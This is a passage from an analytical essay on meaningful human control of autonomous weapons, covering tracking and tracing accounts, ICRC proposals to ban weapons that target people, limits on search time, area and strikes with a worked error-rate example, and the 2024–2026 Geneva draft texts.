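Sharkey would say that she is not in control, however good her briefing was, because approving a target the software selected is level 3. Here his levels are less precise than his reasoning. An operator at level 3 with half an hour, live video and an abort button could deliberate about one proposed vehicle more thoroughly than an operator at level 2 who picks from a list in ten seconds. The five conditions at the end of his guidelines handle this better: full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to changes, active mental participation, time to deliberate, and a means of quickly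 suspending the attack. The operator with half an hour could meet all five, while our operator lacks at least the time to deliberate.

For Amoroso and Tamburrini, much depends on who found the vehicle. If planners had identified it the day before, her task would have been to confirm that nothing had changed, which could justify level 3. But a loitering drone, acting on its own, found it next to a village, so the default applies and she should have chosen the target herself. Their exceptions also require international agreement, and states have not agreed on any.

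The tracking condition shifts the focus from the operator to the attack. If the vehicle had been a tractor, well-tested software on the drone or an operator with a clear picture might have caught the mistake. But if the families had walked back to the village since the briefing, the label would be the same and the picture would still show only the vehicle. The operator would still approve the strike, so the system does not track one of the most important reasons against it.

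The accounts differ most here. Horowitz and Scharre judge the operator by what she knew, and she had good reason to think the village was empty. Tracking concerns what would have happened if she had been wrong. A commander reviewing the strike might well clear the operator and still conclude that nobody should use the system next to a village until the screen shows the surroundings.

### Whose reasons count

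Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons but do not specify whose, so those of designers, lawmakers and policy-makers may count as well as the operator's. They accept the awkward consequence that a war crime can be under meaningful human control. A commander might launch a weapon that she knows cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, to gain a military advantage. They hold that this attack meets both conditions, because the weapon does what she wants and she understands what it will do.

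They reply that control is necessary for acceptable conduct but does not guarantee it. The law already forbids the attack, and control makes the commander culpable. But in the same article they agree with critics of autonomous weapons that present systems are not under control in unstructured surroundings, partly because the systems cannot track the reasoning that international law requires. If the commander's own reasons are enough for control, legal reasoning should matter only when the commander cares about it.

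Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, addresses an ambiguity in the account. A reason can be a consideration that actually motivates someone, or one that should count for her whether or not it motivates her. Veluwenkamp argues that the system must track the second kind. The unlawful attack then fails the test, because the civilians are a reason against it even if the commander ignores them. He also notes that this creates another difficulty. If the reason not to kill children applies to everyone, a weapon that responds to it is not responding to the commander's reasons in particular, so tracking can no longer show who is responsible.

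Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, answer that a person's reasons for acting come from the roles she occupies. They are writing about office software, but the answer suits the military well. A commander must spare civilians because IHL binds her in that role, whatever other reasons everyone has to spare them. Her duties thus cover the civilians' interests, and she remains identifiable as the person responsible. The answer is less helpful when roles conflict, for instance when an ally's rules of engagement are stricter than her own. Baum and colleagues recognise such conflicts and expect the person in charge to settle them explicitly, often after seeing how the system handled a case.

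### How far back responsibility can reach

The tracing condition requires only one suitable person somewhere in the chain, and an investigator who looks far enough back will usually find one. The drunk driver knew that evening that she was going to drive. An engineer who wrote the drone's software five years ago may have known that it confuses tractors with armoured vehicles in dusty conditions, but she knew nothing about this village. Blaming her for the families' deaths seems hard to justify.

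Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing requires people in the chain who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, not only someone to blame afterwards. If there are no such people, the system was not under control, and the nearest engineer does not have to take the blame. They doubt that commanders would qualify at present. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone, including whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with it, whether the staff could deactivate it immediately and how well trained its operators are. Requiring a general to consider all this does not make her able to. So the condition may be harder to meet than the words "at least one" suggest.

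Baum and colleagues argue that a person who sets the terms under which a system acts owes an explanation to those it harms, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This seems right for a commander who chose the area and hour carefully but whose drone still hit a tractor. It would not satisfy Amoroso and Tamburrini, who point out that a war-crimes conviction requires intent or knowledge. They also reject the idea that a state could make up for missing convictions by compensating victims regardless of fault, because compensation repairs harm but does not condemn individuals as criminal law does.

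### A death that nobody decided on

Some scholars, including Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell, hold that a person must make a decision close to the time of each individual attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, arguing that control in the moral sense does not require a person to be near the event in space or time, so a highly autonomous weapon could in principle be under meaningful human control. They cite Roorda's argument that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep enough control even if nobody takes part in the final stage. They accept the principle but doubt that current procedures are good enough for future weapons.

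This deals with the worry about accountability better than the worry about dignity. The philosopher Robert Sparrow bases the appeal to dignity on a relationship between people. He argues that killing, even in war, must be compatible with recognising the other person as a person, and that this relationship is missing when a weapon launches the attack. Susanne Burri thinks a machine following its programming is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting. Amoroso and Tamburrini think her comparison reduces killing to a check on whether the target is legitimate, and they require a human moral agent behind every decision to kill.

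Even they do not require anyone to consider each victim separately. If an officer orders a salvo against a particular line of tanks, they count the attack as the officer's decision even when the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. Like the Geneva chair, they distinguish between a specific group that people chose and a category, such as armoured vehicles, that leaves the weapon to find its own targets. A defender of tracking and tracing can reply that somebody chose the profile and accepted the consequences. People who share Sparrow's view will not find that enough, and better sensors would not change their minds.

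### Cars, offices and the EU AI Act

The 2018 article already applied both conditions to self-driving cars. A car should follow the rules of the road and some of the unwritten conventions between road users, but not one driver's peculiar idea of them. Engineers can also change the surroundings, for example by adding a separate lane to keep a car away from cyclists if it cannot deal with them safely.

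Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio then studied dual-mode cars, which either a person or a computer can drive. They distinguish proximal reasons, which are close to the action, such as braking for this pedestrian, from distal reasons, such as the plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues use this example to show that a car can respond faultlessly to every proximal reason and still not serve the plan. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla drivers, uses a finer scale of moral, strategic, tactical and operational reasons, from respecting regulations down to turning the wheel. A driver who wants a smooth lane change has a tactical reason, and the car tracks it if she finds the change smooth. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares measurements of drivers' behaviour with their answers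 to questionnaires. These answers are useful because drivers experience the result at once, but a weapon operator's feeling of being in control is much weaker evidence about a strike several kilometres away.

To give engineers something more specific than two conditions, *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2021) proposed four properties that a whole system of people and machines should have in any field. Its builders should explicitly define the morally sensitive situations in which it may operate. The people and machines should represent the task, the surroundings and each other in compatible ways. No one should bear more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the system justify. The machine's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The third property would protect the operator who had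 six seconds and a cropped picture from taking the whole blame.

By then, tracking and tracing had become a general way of thinking about control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) presents them as a framework for AI as a whole and warns that tracking is not value-neutral, because someone has to choose which reasons matter. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts them to research, where tracing means that scientists can understand a model's behaviour by the standards of their own discipline.

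Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires "human oversight" of high-risk AI systems. Providers will have to design these systems so that people can understand their capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These requirements are closer to Sharkey's conditions than to tracking, because they focus on what a person can do while the system is running. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to the drone.

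Baum and colleagues think that oversight of this kind is not enough for AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own. They imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. If she had to approve each one, the agent would be no use to her. Each decision to decline a meeting may be defensible, yet by the end of the week the agent has mostly turned away students, whose requests tend to come at short notice, and she would never have wanted that. They propose that she write down the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values that should guide it and the situations in which it must come back to her. She would then inspect its record and revise the instructions. They argue that this supplements intervention while the system is running and is arguably compatible with Article 14.

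### What carries over from weapons

A commander who sets a target profile, an area and an hour is doing much the same thing as the research leader. The problem of the declined students can also arise in war. A dozen strikes on vehicles may each be lawful and sensible but together close the only road out of a village. An operator who approves them one at a time, even slowly, may not notice the combined effect.

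Learning by revision works badly for weapons. The research leader can apologise to her students and change the instructions, but a commander who revises a target profile after a bad strike does so after people have died, so weapons must rely much more on testing before use. Keeping the system away from situations it cannot handle, as a separate lane does for cars, works at sea and in deserts. Elsewhere it depends on the enemy, who can move a radar beside an apartment block because the weapon handles that situation badly.

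*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper by military researchers, proposes replacing meaningful human control with meaningful human command for military robots. It takes control to mean that an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene in them, and argues that this limits the autonomy that makes the robots useful. The objection is fair against the more demanding of Sharkey's levels. It has less force against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who never required direct intervention. A commander who understood her robots and took responsibility for them would go a long way towards meeting their second condition.

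## Choosing the targets: objects only, or people too

A commander who controls a weapon by setting limits in advance has to decide whether it may attack people or only objects such as radars or tanks. In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to limit that choice by banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature.

### What the two rules would cover

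The ICRC's ban would forbid states to develop or use an autonomous weapon that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" sets off, or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The quoted words also appear in the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines, but the ICRC's rule goes further because it covers weapons "designed or used" in this way. A soldier who loads the heat pattern of a human body into a drone sold for hunting vehicles would break the rule, even if the company that sold it had not. The wording about other ways of representing people seems to be aimed at weapons that search for substitutes, such as helmets, rifles or one particular mobile phone, which somebody is wearing or holding.

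The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Under Additional Protocol I, an object can also be a military objective because of its location, purpose or use. A hill can become one by location, a hotel by purpose if an army plans to put its headquarters there, and a bus by use while soldiers ride in it.

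Its example of the bus explains why. A drone sent to find the bus while soldiers were aboard will still attack it once it is carrying only civilians again, because the bus has the same shape and heat pattern. Tanks do not switch to civilian use in this way. The ICRC claims only that the risk of hitting a protected object is significantly lower with tanks and radars. The limit does not protect civilians near the tank, so the commander still has to consider proportionality.

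If autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, the effect on an army would depend on its enemy. An army fighting another army could still use them against most of the targets it wants them for. If the enemy were an armed group that drives pick-up trucks, the limit would rule out nearly all the vehicles, since the trucks are military objectives only because of how the group uses them. Many civilians drive pick-ups on the same roads, so the limit would exclude the most targets where a weapon is most likely to hit a civilian vehicle by mistake.

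The limit on objects might not protect people by itself, because lawyers often count fighters among "military objectives" and a state could argue that a soldier is one by nature. The ban on targeting people closes that loophole.

### Surrender and wounds

Two cases help to test the arguments. In one, a commander sends a Harpy, the radar-hunting munition, against an enemy air-defence radar that has a crew of six and stands in open country. In the other, a platoon holds a trench and expects an infantry assault at night. A machine gun with a thermal camera stands in front of the trench and, once activated, fires at any person who comes within 300 metres. No civilians live nearby. The ICRC's rules would allow the Harpy and forbid the gun.

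The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It is concerned about harm to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering, and about breaches of the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The law protects an attacker who has been hit in the leg and is crawling away, and one who has dropped his rifle and is walking forward with his hands up. Both still fit the gun's target profile, because each is a warm human shape within 300 metres.

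Some governments share the worry. According to the UN's automatic transcript, Sri Lanka told the Geneva group in September 2026 that recognising surrender takes subjective reasoning that machines cannot perform. At a consultation in May 2025, covered by Reaching Critical Will, Ireland said that people must exercise more judgement where targets are harder to distinguish, such as when fighters are out of action. Ireland did not conclude that such weapons must never be used against people.

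Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting are even harder to recognise, because their status depends on what they are doing and sometimes on why. A man carrying a box towards the trench at night may be bringing ammunition to the attackers or fleeing his home with his belongings, and the camera would show the same thing in either case. This question will rarely arise around this trench, but it would arise constantly beside a village.

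Most of these difficulties disappear when the target is a radar station. If the crew switch off the transmitter and walk away, the Harpy has no signal to match. But a tank crew may try to surrender by hanging a white cloth from the turret, and a drone that looks only for the shape of a tank will attack anyway. The ICRC's rules would permit that drone, so they leave part of the surrender problem unsolved.

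Armies already kill surrendering soldiers without knowing it. If the platoon called in artillery, the shells could kill the man with his hands up, and the bombardment might still be lawful. But the artillery crew would be aiming at a place where they believe soldiers are fighting, while the gun detects this particular man and fires at him. The law forbids making a wounded or surrendering person the object of an attack, which is different from killing him with a shell aimed at others.

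This reply does not address an argument Finland made in September. Every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can call it off. Software on board an autonomous weapon could abort the attack later than any person could, so a munition that recognised raised hands in the last second would spare someone a shell would have killed.

A central question is therefore whether sensors can become good enough. Detecting raised arms in a clear picture is not very difficult. Identifying a wounded man lying still is much harder, because he looks like a healthy man taking cover. A soldier watching the same thermal picture would often get it wrong too, which strengthens the case for the gun if it only has to match human performance.

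But surrender is also an exchange between two sides. Once the enemy learns that the gun will not fire on anyone with raised hands, some attackers may advance with their hands up. That trick is illegal, but the platoon will be tempted to switch the feature off. A soldier who suspects a trick can shout at the men to stop, throw down their weapons and lie on the ground, and then see whether they do. A better camera would not help a gun do this, though a more elaborate machine might be able to, and a ban "in all circumstances" would rule that machine out in advance. The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years and could revisit the ban, although under the consensus rule a single state could block lifting it.

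### Crews, infantry and dignity

Under the ICRC's proposed rules, an autonomous weapon could sink a warship with hundreds of people on board but could not shoot one sniper. This seems arbitrary if the purpose is to save soldiers' lives. It seems less arbitrary if the purpose is to avoid attacking protected people by mistake, because a radar remains military equipment whatever its crew intend, but a soldier can become protected in a second, for example by surrendering.

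The objection is stronger against the argument from dignity. If being killed by a profile match is degrading, it is hard to see why the six people in the radar station are better off than the man in front of the trench. One reply is that the Harpy classified a radar, and nobody classified the crew as things to destroy. But no person considered the crew members' lives individually either. Anyone who bases the ban mainly on dignity should probably want it to cover crewed objects too, or explain why being classified matters more than being killed.

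Bias is another reason to treat people differently from objects as targets. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* (2025) warns that biases in a weapon's design could lead to discrimination against individuals or groups, and treats this as mainly a problem for weapons that target people. Bias hardly matters at the trench while the gun fires at everyone. It would start to matter if engineers made the gun more selective, as critics of the ban hope they will, perhaps by training it to recognise fighters by their clothing, build or way of moving.

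Those critics also argue on military grounds that the platoon in the trench may face far more infantry than tanks, and that the ban would leave it without autonomous weapons against an infantry attack, the kind it most expects.

The platoon has less need for autonomy than the Harpy does. The Harpy has to work alone because the radar may be far behind enemy lines and may transmit only briefly. Men on foot need at least a minute or two to cross 300 metres, and the gun is close enough to connect to the trench by cable. Under the ban, the platoon could keep the gun and the camera as long as a soldier decided whom to shoot. The mine convention similarly bans mines that the victim sets off but allows charges that soldiers fire themselves. Someone in the platoon would have to stay awake, and in a mass assault one soldier at a screen might not keep up. These are real drawbacks on the worst nights,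 but they do not show that defending a trench generally requires a gun that chooses people on its own.

### Whether existing law is enough

Israel told the group in September that existing IHL is sufficient to regulate any weapon with autonomous capabilities. On this view, if a weapon cannot distinguish a surrendering soldier from an attacking one, using it where people may surrender is already unlawful, so a special ban would add nothing.

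For the radar station this is nearly right. The target is plainly military, the surroundings are empty, and the general rules cover the rest. At the trench, under the same rules, the platoon commander must estimate before dark how likely it is that somebody will be wounded or surrender in front of the gun, and whether the gun will detect this. Two honest commanders could reach opposite answers, and an investigator would struggle to prove either wrong. With a ban, the investigator would only need to establish whether the target profile represented a person. The ban would also forbid some lawful uses, perhaps in a sealed strip of ground that only an attacker could enter.

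In the May 2025 consultation, Austria defended adding new concepts to the law and cited the Convention on Cluster Munitions as an earlier attempt to address humanitarian concerns in this way.

These weapons could spread, which is a reason to ban them even if every army uses them well. The ICRC sees a risk that once states develop them, police and other security forces will use them too. Human rights law lets police use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a gun that fires at everyone within 300 metres cannot try a warning or an arrest first. The ICRC also notes that states and armed groups have acquired, modified and misused other weapons. Few police forces or criminal gangs have any use for a radar-hunting munition, but the trench gun would work on a border fence without modification.

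A ban binds states, but an armed group could still fit a commercial drone with software that recognises people. The lack of factory-made weapons to buy, capture or copy would make this harder, though probably less so over time. A protocol to the CCW would also apply to armed conflict but not to ordinary policing, so its prohibition on developing the weapons would affect the police more than its prohibition on using them.

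### The drafts from 2024 to 2026

For a time, the Geneva drafts contained a version of the limit on objects. The table shows how each successive wording would treat both the ICRC's bus while it carries soldiers and an enemy soldier on foot. Where an entry reads "allowed", the general rules on attacks still apply.

| Version | Permitted targets | Bus carrying soldiers | Soldier on foot |
|---|---|---|---|
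| Draft of November 2024 | Objects that are military objectives by nature | Excluded | Excluded |
| Draft of December 2025 | "Military objects" | Unclear | Excluded, if read literally |
| Draft of July 2026 | Limits on types of target, without specifying which | Allowed | Allowed |
| ICRC proposal, August 2026 | Military objectives by nature, with a separate ban on targeting people | Excluded | Excluded |
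| US proposal, September 2026 | Military objectives | Allowed | Allowed |

Article 36 saw the 2024 wording as an inadequate attempt to deal with weapons that target people, and wanted states to consider the problem in more depth and write more effective rules. According to the ICRC, the limit was still in the draft of May 2025. Varella (2025) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that a joint statement by 42 states that September endorsed the text as a whole, so the statement is only weak evidence of support for this clause.

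The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's text lists several measures that states "should" take, including restricting the use of LAWS to "military objects". The phrase is odd because Additional Protocol I contrasts civilian objects with military objectives. Read literally, it excludes people, since they are not objects. But the text omits "by nature", so a state could claim that a bus full of soldiers is a military object for as long as they are on it. The ICRC cites the paragraph as an example of the limit to military objectives by nature, so it apparently took the two phrases to mean the same. It is unclear whether the drafters intended a different meaning.

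The December text did not prohibit targeting people as such. When the chair presented it to observers in January 2026, some asked for an explicit ban, according to Acheson's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (2026). The chair was by then urging delegations not to suggest new ideas, because he wanted to finish the text that year.

The "military objects" clause had been removed by July 2026. The ICRC wrote in August that its removal and the absence of a ban on targeting people significantly undermined the text. On 1 September the ICRC asked the group to restore the clause limiting targets to military objectives by nature, and Stop Killer Robots also regretted its removal, according to the UN's transcript of that morning. Nigeria and Norway wanted to restore a different deleted limit, on the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. Neither mentioned the "military objects" clause when it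 spoke that afternoon.

Most of the opposition was to mandatory measures in general. Türkiye warned against making the list of measures compulsory, and Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. The American delegation proposed measures that direct attacks against "military objectives, such as adjusting the types of targets", which would let the user choose between a radar and a trench. China was willing to keep the reference to types of targets, although it found the limits on duration and area too restrictive. Russia had said in May 2025 that limiting target types is one way to exercise control, but that each state should choose whether to use it.

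Supporters of a ban did not insist on it that week either. In a statement published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty said that the prohibitions should extend to weapons that target people but that this could wait for negotiations. The ICRC similarly treated its additions as necessary for a future treaty and the existing draft as good enough to start from. Both wanted to protect the draft from other delegations that were trying to weaken it, and to secure a negotiating mandate, which the November conference did not grant.

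## Limiting time, area and number of attacks

A commander who has decided what a weapon may attack must also decide how long it may search, where, in what surroundings, and how many times it may strike. If she cannot steer it after launch, these four limits are most of the control she has.

### The 2020 scheme

Much of the current thinking about these limits goes back to a workshop that SIPRI and the ICRC held in Stockholm in June 2019. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) drew on it in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* to sort the ways of controlling an autonomous weapon into three kinds. First, users can restrict the weapon's targets and task, how long and where it operates, its effects, and how it shuts down. Limits on time, area and number of strikes are of this kind. Second, users can control the environment by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping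 civilians out. Third, they can supervise the weapon and step in when necessary.

The experts at the workshop disagreed about why users need such measures. Some saw them as a response to present technology, so a more sophisticated weapon would need less control. Others held that the law requires people to make judgements about each attack however good the weapon becomes, so strict limits would always be necessary. Both groups accepted all three kinds of control as a minimum.

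Boulanin and colleagues doubt that restrictions on the weapon are enough on their own, except possibly against targets that are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles. Against other targets, such as a bridge, the user would also have to control the surroundings while the weapon operated.

### What each limit prevents and costs

The commander's information about the area starts to go out of date as soon as she launches, and a time limit ends the search before too much has changed. In the example of the drone searching farmland for armoured vehicles, the families on tractors arrive after forty minutes. If the commander had limited the search to twenty minutes, she would have had to check the area again before sending another drone.

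With a short search, she needs more launches and will miss vehicles that come out of hiding only briefly. The disadvantage is greater against radars. While a radar crew suspects that a Harpy is overhead, it may keep its transmitter off, which protects the attacker's aircraft even if the munition never strikes. A short search loses most of that protection.

An area limit keeps the weapon over ground that the staff has studied. The limit depends on navigation, so if the enemy jams satellite positioning, a drone may leave its area without detecting that it has done so. The limit is also hard to use against moving targets. If scouts saw a rocket launcher ten minutes ago and it can travel at 40 km an hour, it could now be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square km. Limiting the search to 2 square km around the last sighting would spare most of the civilians in that circle, but the weapon would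 probably not find the launcher.

A commander can choose an area without civilians or clear civilians from one. Armies fence off and mark minefields, and the crews of air-defence systems use radar and radio to warn civilian ships and aircraft away. Such warnings also give the enemy information, and they work only if civilians receive and obey them. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes radioed an approaching Iranian airliner, got no answer and shot it down, killing 290 people. The crew decided to fire, but an autonomous system that treated silence as a sign of hostility would be prone to the same mistake.

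Boulanin and colleagues conclude that when an army cannot exclude civilians from an area, the user cannot foresee a weapon's effects from planning assumptions alone and must combine limits on time and area with live supervision. They suggest that human supervision is necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. For example, some tanks have an active protection system that automatically shoots down incoming rockets, and the crew can switch it off when the surroundings make it dangerous, such as on entering a town. Nobody can do this with a munition they cannot contact, so it must be kept away from towns.

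A cap on the number of strikes limits how often a weapon can repeat a mistake. Norway described it to the Geneva group in September 2026 as a limit on engagements before somebody has to authorise the weapon again, according to the UN's automatic transcript. The pause lets people check what the weapon has hit. In an attack on scattered vehicles, the cap mostly causes delay, provided the weapon has a radio link or can return. But a cap of three would make no sense for a gun defending a ship against four missiles.

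### An illustrative search for rocket launchers

In a hypothetical example, a munition with several warheads searches 20 square km for rocket launchers mounted on trucks. The area contains 5 civilian trucks per square km, or 100 altogether. The software mistakes 1 civilian truck in 100 for a launcher, so on average it makes 1 false identification. It also finds 90% of the 4 real launchers, or 3.6 on average. Of its 4.6 identifications, 1 is false, or about 22%.

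An error rate of 1 in 100 sounds low, but there are twenty-five civilian trucks for every launcher. The number of false identifications depends on how many civilian trucks the weapon examines:

false identifications = error rate × (trucks per square km × area + trucks entering per hour × hours)

Now suppose the staff learns that all four launchers are in one 2-square-km part of the area, and the commander limits the search to that part. The weapon examines 10 civilian trucks and makes 0.1 false identifications on average. It still finds 3.6 launchers, so the share of its identifications that are false falls to about 3%.

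The improvement comes from knowing where the launchers are. If the commander picked 2 square km at random, she would expect to cover a tenth of the trucks and a tenth of the launchers, so the share would still be about 22%. She would endanger fewer civilians only because she was attacking less.

Letting the weapon search for longer can undo the gain from a smaller area. Suppose a main road crosses the smaller area and brings in 30 more civilian trucks an hour, while the launchers stay where they are. The weapon has examined 40 trucks after one hour and 100 after three. That is as many as in the original 20 square km, and the share is back at 22%.

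| Search | Civilian trucks examined | False identifications | Launchers found | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 square km, no new traffic | 100 | 1 | 3.6 | 22% |
| 2 square km holding all four launchers, no new traffic | 10 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 3% |
| 2 square km chosen at random, no new traffic | 10 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 22% |
| 2 square km holding all four, one hour of traffic | 40 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 10% |
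| 2 square km holding all four, three hours of traffic | 100 | 1 | 3.6 | 22% |
| 140 square km around a ten-minute-old sighting of all four | 700 | 7 | 3.6 | 66% |

The last row explains much of the military interest in autonomous search and much of the worry about it. The commander wants a weapon that can search 140 square km because she does not know where the launchers have gone. With this software and this much traffic, about two-thirds of the vehicles the weapon identified as launchers would be civilian trucks.

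A cap on strikes limits how many civilian trucks the weapon can destroy, but it doesn't make each strike more accurate. Suppose that in the original search the commander allows only two strikes, that each strike destroys its target, and that the weapon comes across trucks and launchers in random order. On average it will then destroy about 0.4 civilian trucks instead of 1, and about 1.6 launchers instead of 3.6, so roughly one strike in five is still wrong. The cap is most valuable when the assumed error rate is too low. If 20 of the 100 trucks carry long pipes and the software takes every one of them for a launcher, a weapon with enough warheads could destroy all 20, while a capped weapon could destroy at most two.

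Ten munitions limited to one strike each could still destroy ten trucks, so the commander needs to cap strikes across the whole attack. The Geneva characterisation covers several weapons that work together as one system, so the draft's limit on engagements could apply to a whole group. The draft does not settle how to count engagements by weapons that she launches together but that do not communicate with each other.

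### What the calculation leaves out

The error rate of 1 in 100 is an average over a particular set of conditions, and the weapon may be used in others. If dust raised the rate to 5 in 100 and the weapon found only 60% of the launchers, the share of false identifications in the smaller area would rise from 3% to 17%. Cluttered ground could have a similar effect.

The calculation also counts each truck as one chance of error, but a circling munition may examine the same truck many times. If it did so ten times and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false identification would rise from 1% to almost 10%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a truck that resembles a launcher from one angle will often resemble one from another. The real figure would lie between 1% and 10%, and the commander would need to know how the software combines its readings to estimate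 it more precisely.

The enemy has reason to make the figures worse. It can set out decoys to use up the permitted strikes, or park its launchers in a truck depot, where a small search area may hold as many civilian vehicles as a large one elsewhere. Boulanin and colleagues warned in 2020 that an intelligent adversary could easily trick autonomous systems. Software has improved since then, but enemies have also had more opportunity to study it, and tests against uncooperative targets cover only the tricks the testers thought of.

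Civilian traffic can also rise far above the average of 30 trucks an hour after the commander has set the limits. If a nearby town starts to evacuate, a whole day's traffic may come down the road in twenty minutes. A time limit that was sensible for an average day may then be too long, and the commander cannot shorten it without a radio link.

Even an accurate figure for false identifications would not be enough for her to judge whether the attack was lawful. A strike on a real launcher can kill people in the next vehicle, who are not included in the calculation. Boulanin and colleagues report that many experts accept using statistical tools to aid the proportionality judgement but not to replace it. A result of 66% would be a good reason to call off an attack, but a result of 3% does not make one acceptable.

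### Guns, mines and loitering munitions

Weapons already in service differ greatly in how tightly their users can limit them. The table compares four. The torpedo mine is an anchored capsule that releases a homing torpedo when it detects a submarine. The US Navy's version, CAPTOR, is now retired.

| Weapon | Time | Area | Surroundings | Strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship-defence gun, such as Phalanx | While the crew keeps it switched on | A short distance around the ship | Usually open sea, where the crew can warn others away | Several, until the crew stops it or the ammunition runs out |
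| Encapsulated torpedo mine, such as CAPTOR | Weeks or months | Water within range of the anchored mine | Deep water with few civilian objects that sound like a submarine | One |
| Loitering anti-radar munition, such as the Harpy | Hours | A search area that the operators choose, possibly large | Whatever happens to be beside the radar | One for each munition |
| Anti-personnel landmine | Years, if nothing disables it | The spot where it lies | Fences and signs, if anyone maintains them | One |

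The gun has no tight limit on the number of strikes, but its crew is watching. The torpedo mine may wait for months, which would be reckless on a road but is acceptable under water because civilians do not travel in the kind of submarine it detects. A neutral country's submarine might still pass, however. The Harpy has looser limits than the gun on both time and area, so it depends more on its target profile.

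Boulanin and colleagues' claim that all existing autonomous weapons operate under direct human supervision is too broad, because their own examples include landmines, which nobody can supervise. They added that most loitering munitions are meant to have a person watching through onboard or external sensors. Without that supervision, a Harpy relies entirely on the limits its operators set before launch.

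### Fixed limits in mine law

International law already sets a time limit for some mines, which, like autonomous weapons, wait for targets their users have not chosen. The Eighth Hague Convention of 1907 requires unanchored contact mines at sea to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. Anchored mines have no such deadline, but must become harmless if they break loose. The difference makes sense because a drifting mine covers more water the longer it stays active, while an anchored one stays where it was laid.

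A 1996 protocol to the CCW sets limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must ensure that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Hand-laid mines must meet the same standard unless they are in a marked, fenced and monitored area that effectively keeps civilians out. For these mines, an army can therefore control access to the area instead of limiting how long the mines work.

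Boulanin and colleagues note that fences and warning signs around anti-personnel mines proved ineffective at reducing the risk to civilians, and most states banned the mines altogether in 1997. Somebody has to maintain a fence after the front has moved on, whereas a timer that disables the mine needs no maintenance, provided it works.

### Limits without numbers in the Geneva texts

The Geneva drafts largely follow the 2020 study's scheme. In its December 2025 text, the GGE on LAWS asked states to limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements, and to keep the weapon within a defined perimeter. The weapon must also allow timely deactivation "and/or" have a way of destroying or disabling itself. The "and/or" allows a commander to use a drone she cannot recall, provided it destroys itself at the end of the search. Self-destruction protects people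 who might otherwise find the drone a week later, but not the families who arrive after forty minutes.

The same draft says that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human involvement, including by learning during the operation. Without this rule the other limits would mean little, because a drone that found no launchers in its 2 square km could extend the search to the next village. Israel proposed in September 2026 to forbid only changes that would violate IHL, arguing that lawful updates may take place within limits people have set beforehand. This is reasonable for a change of route but much less so for a larger area, because the commander assessed the risk to civilians only in the area she chose.

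Norway wanted the deleted limit on engagements restored. It accepted that the broader phrase "scale of the operation" already covered this limit, but asked for the list to be as concrete as possible. According to the UN's transcript, the ICRC also supported restoring the limit and named Portugal, Ireland and Egypt as having asked for the same thing. The worked example supports their request, because a cap on strikes is the only one of the four limits that holds when the commander is wrong about both the traffic and the software.

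The ICRC itself noted that none of these measures included a numerical limit, and cited this as evidence that the list was already flexible. It added that some of the measures require only that a user *can* limit the weapon. On that reading, every drone would need an adjustable timer, but a commander could leave it at the maximum.

A single maximum would be hard to defend. In the example, the share of false identifications in the same 2 square km was 3% or 22%, depending on the traffic, and a duration suited to a road would be too short for a torpedo mine. But an investigator can check compliance with a fixed limit far more easily than whether a commander limited the duration adequately. Negotiators could borrow the structure of the 1996 protocol and set a fixed maximum duration for places where civilians may be present, allowing longer searches only where the user has excluded civilians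 and keeps watch.

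## Dividing control among designers, commanders and operators

A commander can limit a weapon's time, area and number of strikes, but only within the options other people have given her. Engineers, testers, lawyers, buyers and staff officers have already made decisions about the weapon or the target, sometimes years earlier. People who come later can usually refuse to use the weapon, but they can rarely supply what was left out.

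### Before the weapon reaches a unit

Suppose an army wants a loitering munition that searches for and attacks truck-mounted rocket launchers. The officers who write the requirements ask for long range and a low price, but not for a radio link that works under jamming. Commanders who use the munition in a jammed area will then have no way to recall it, so they can only decide whether to launch it.

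Engineers collect pictures of launchers and other trucks to train the recognition software. If the pictures include no trucks carrying long pipes, the software may mistake such trucks for launchers. A commander cannot add the missing pictures on the day of an attack. She can keep the munition away from a pipe factory, but only if somebody has told her about the gap.

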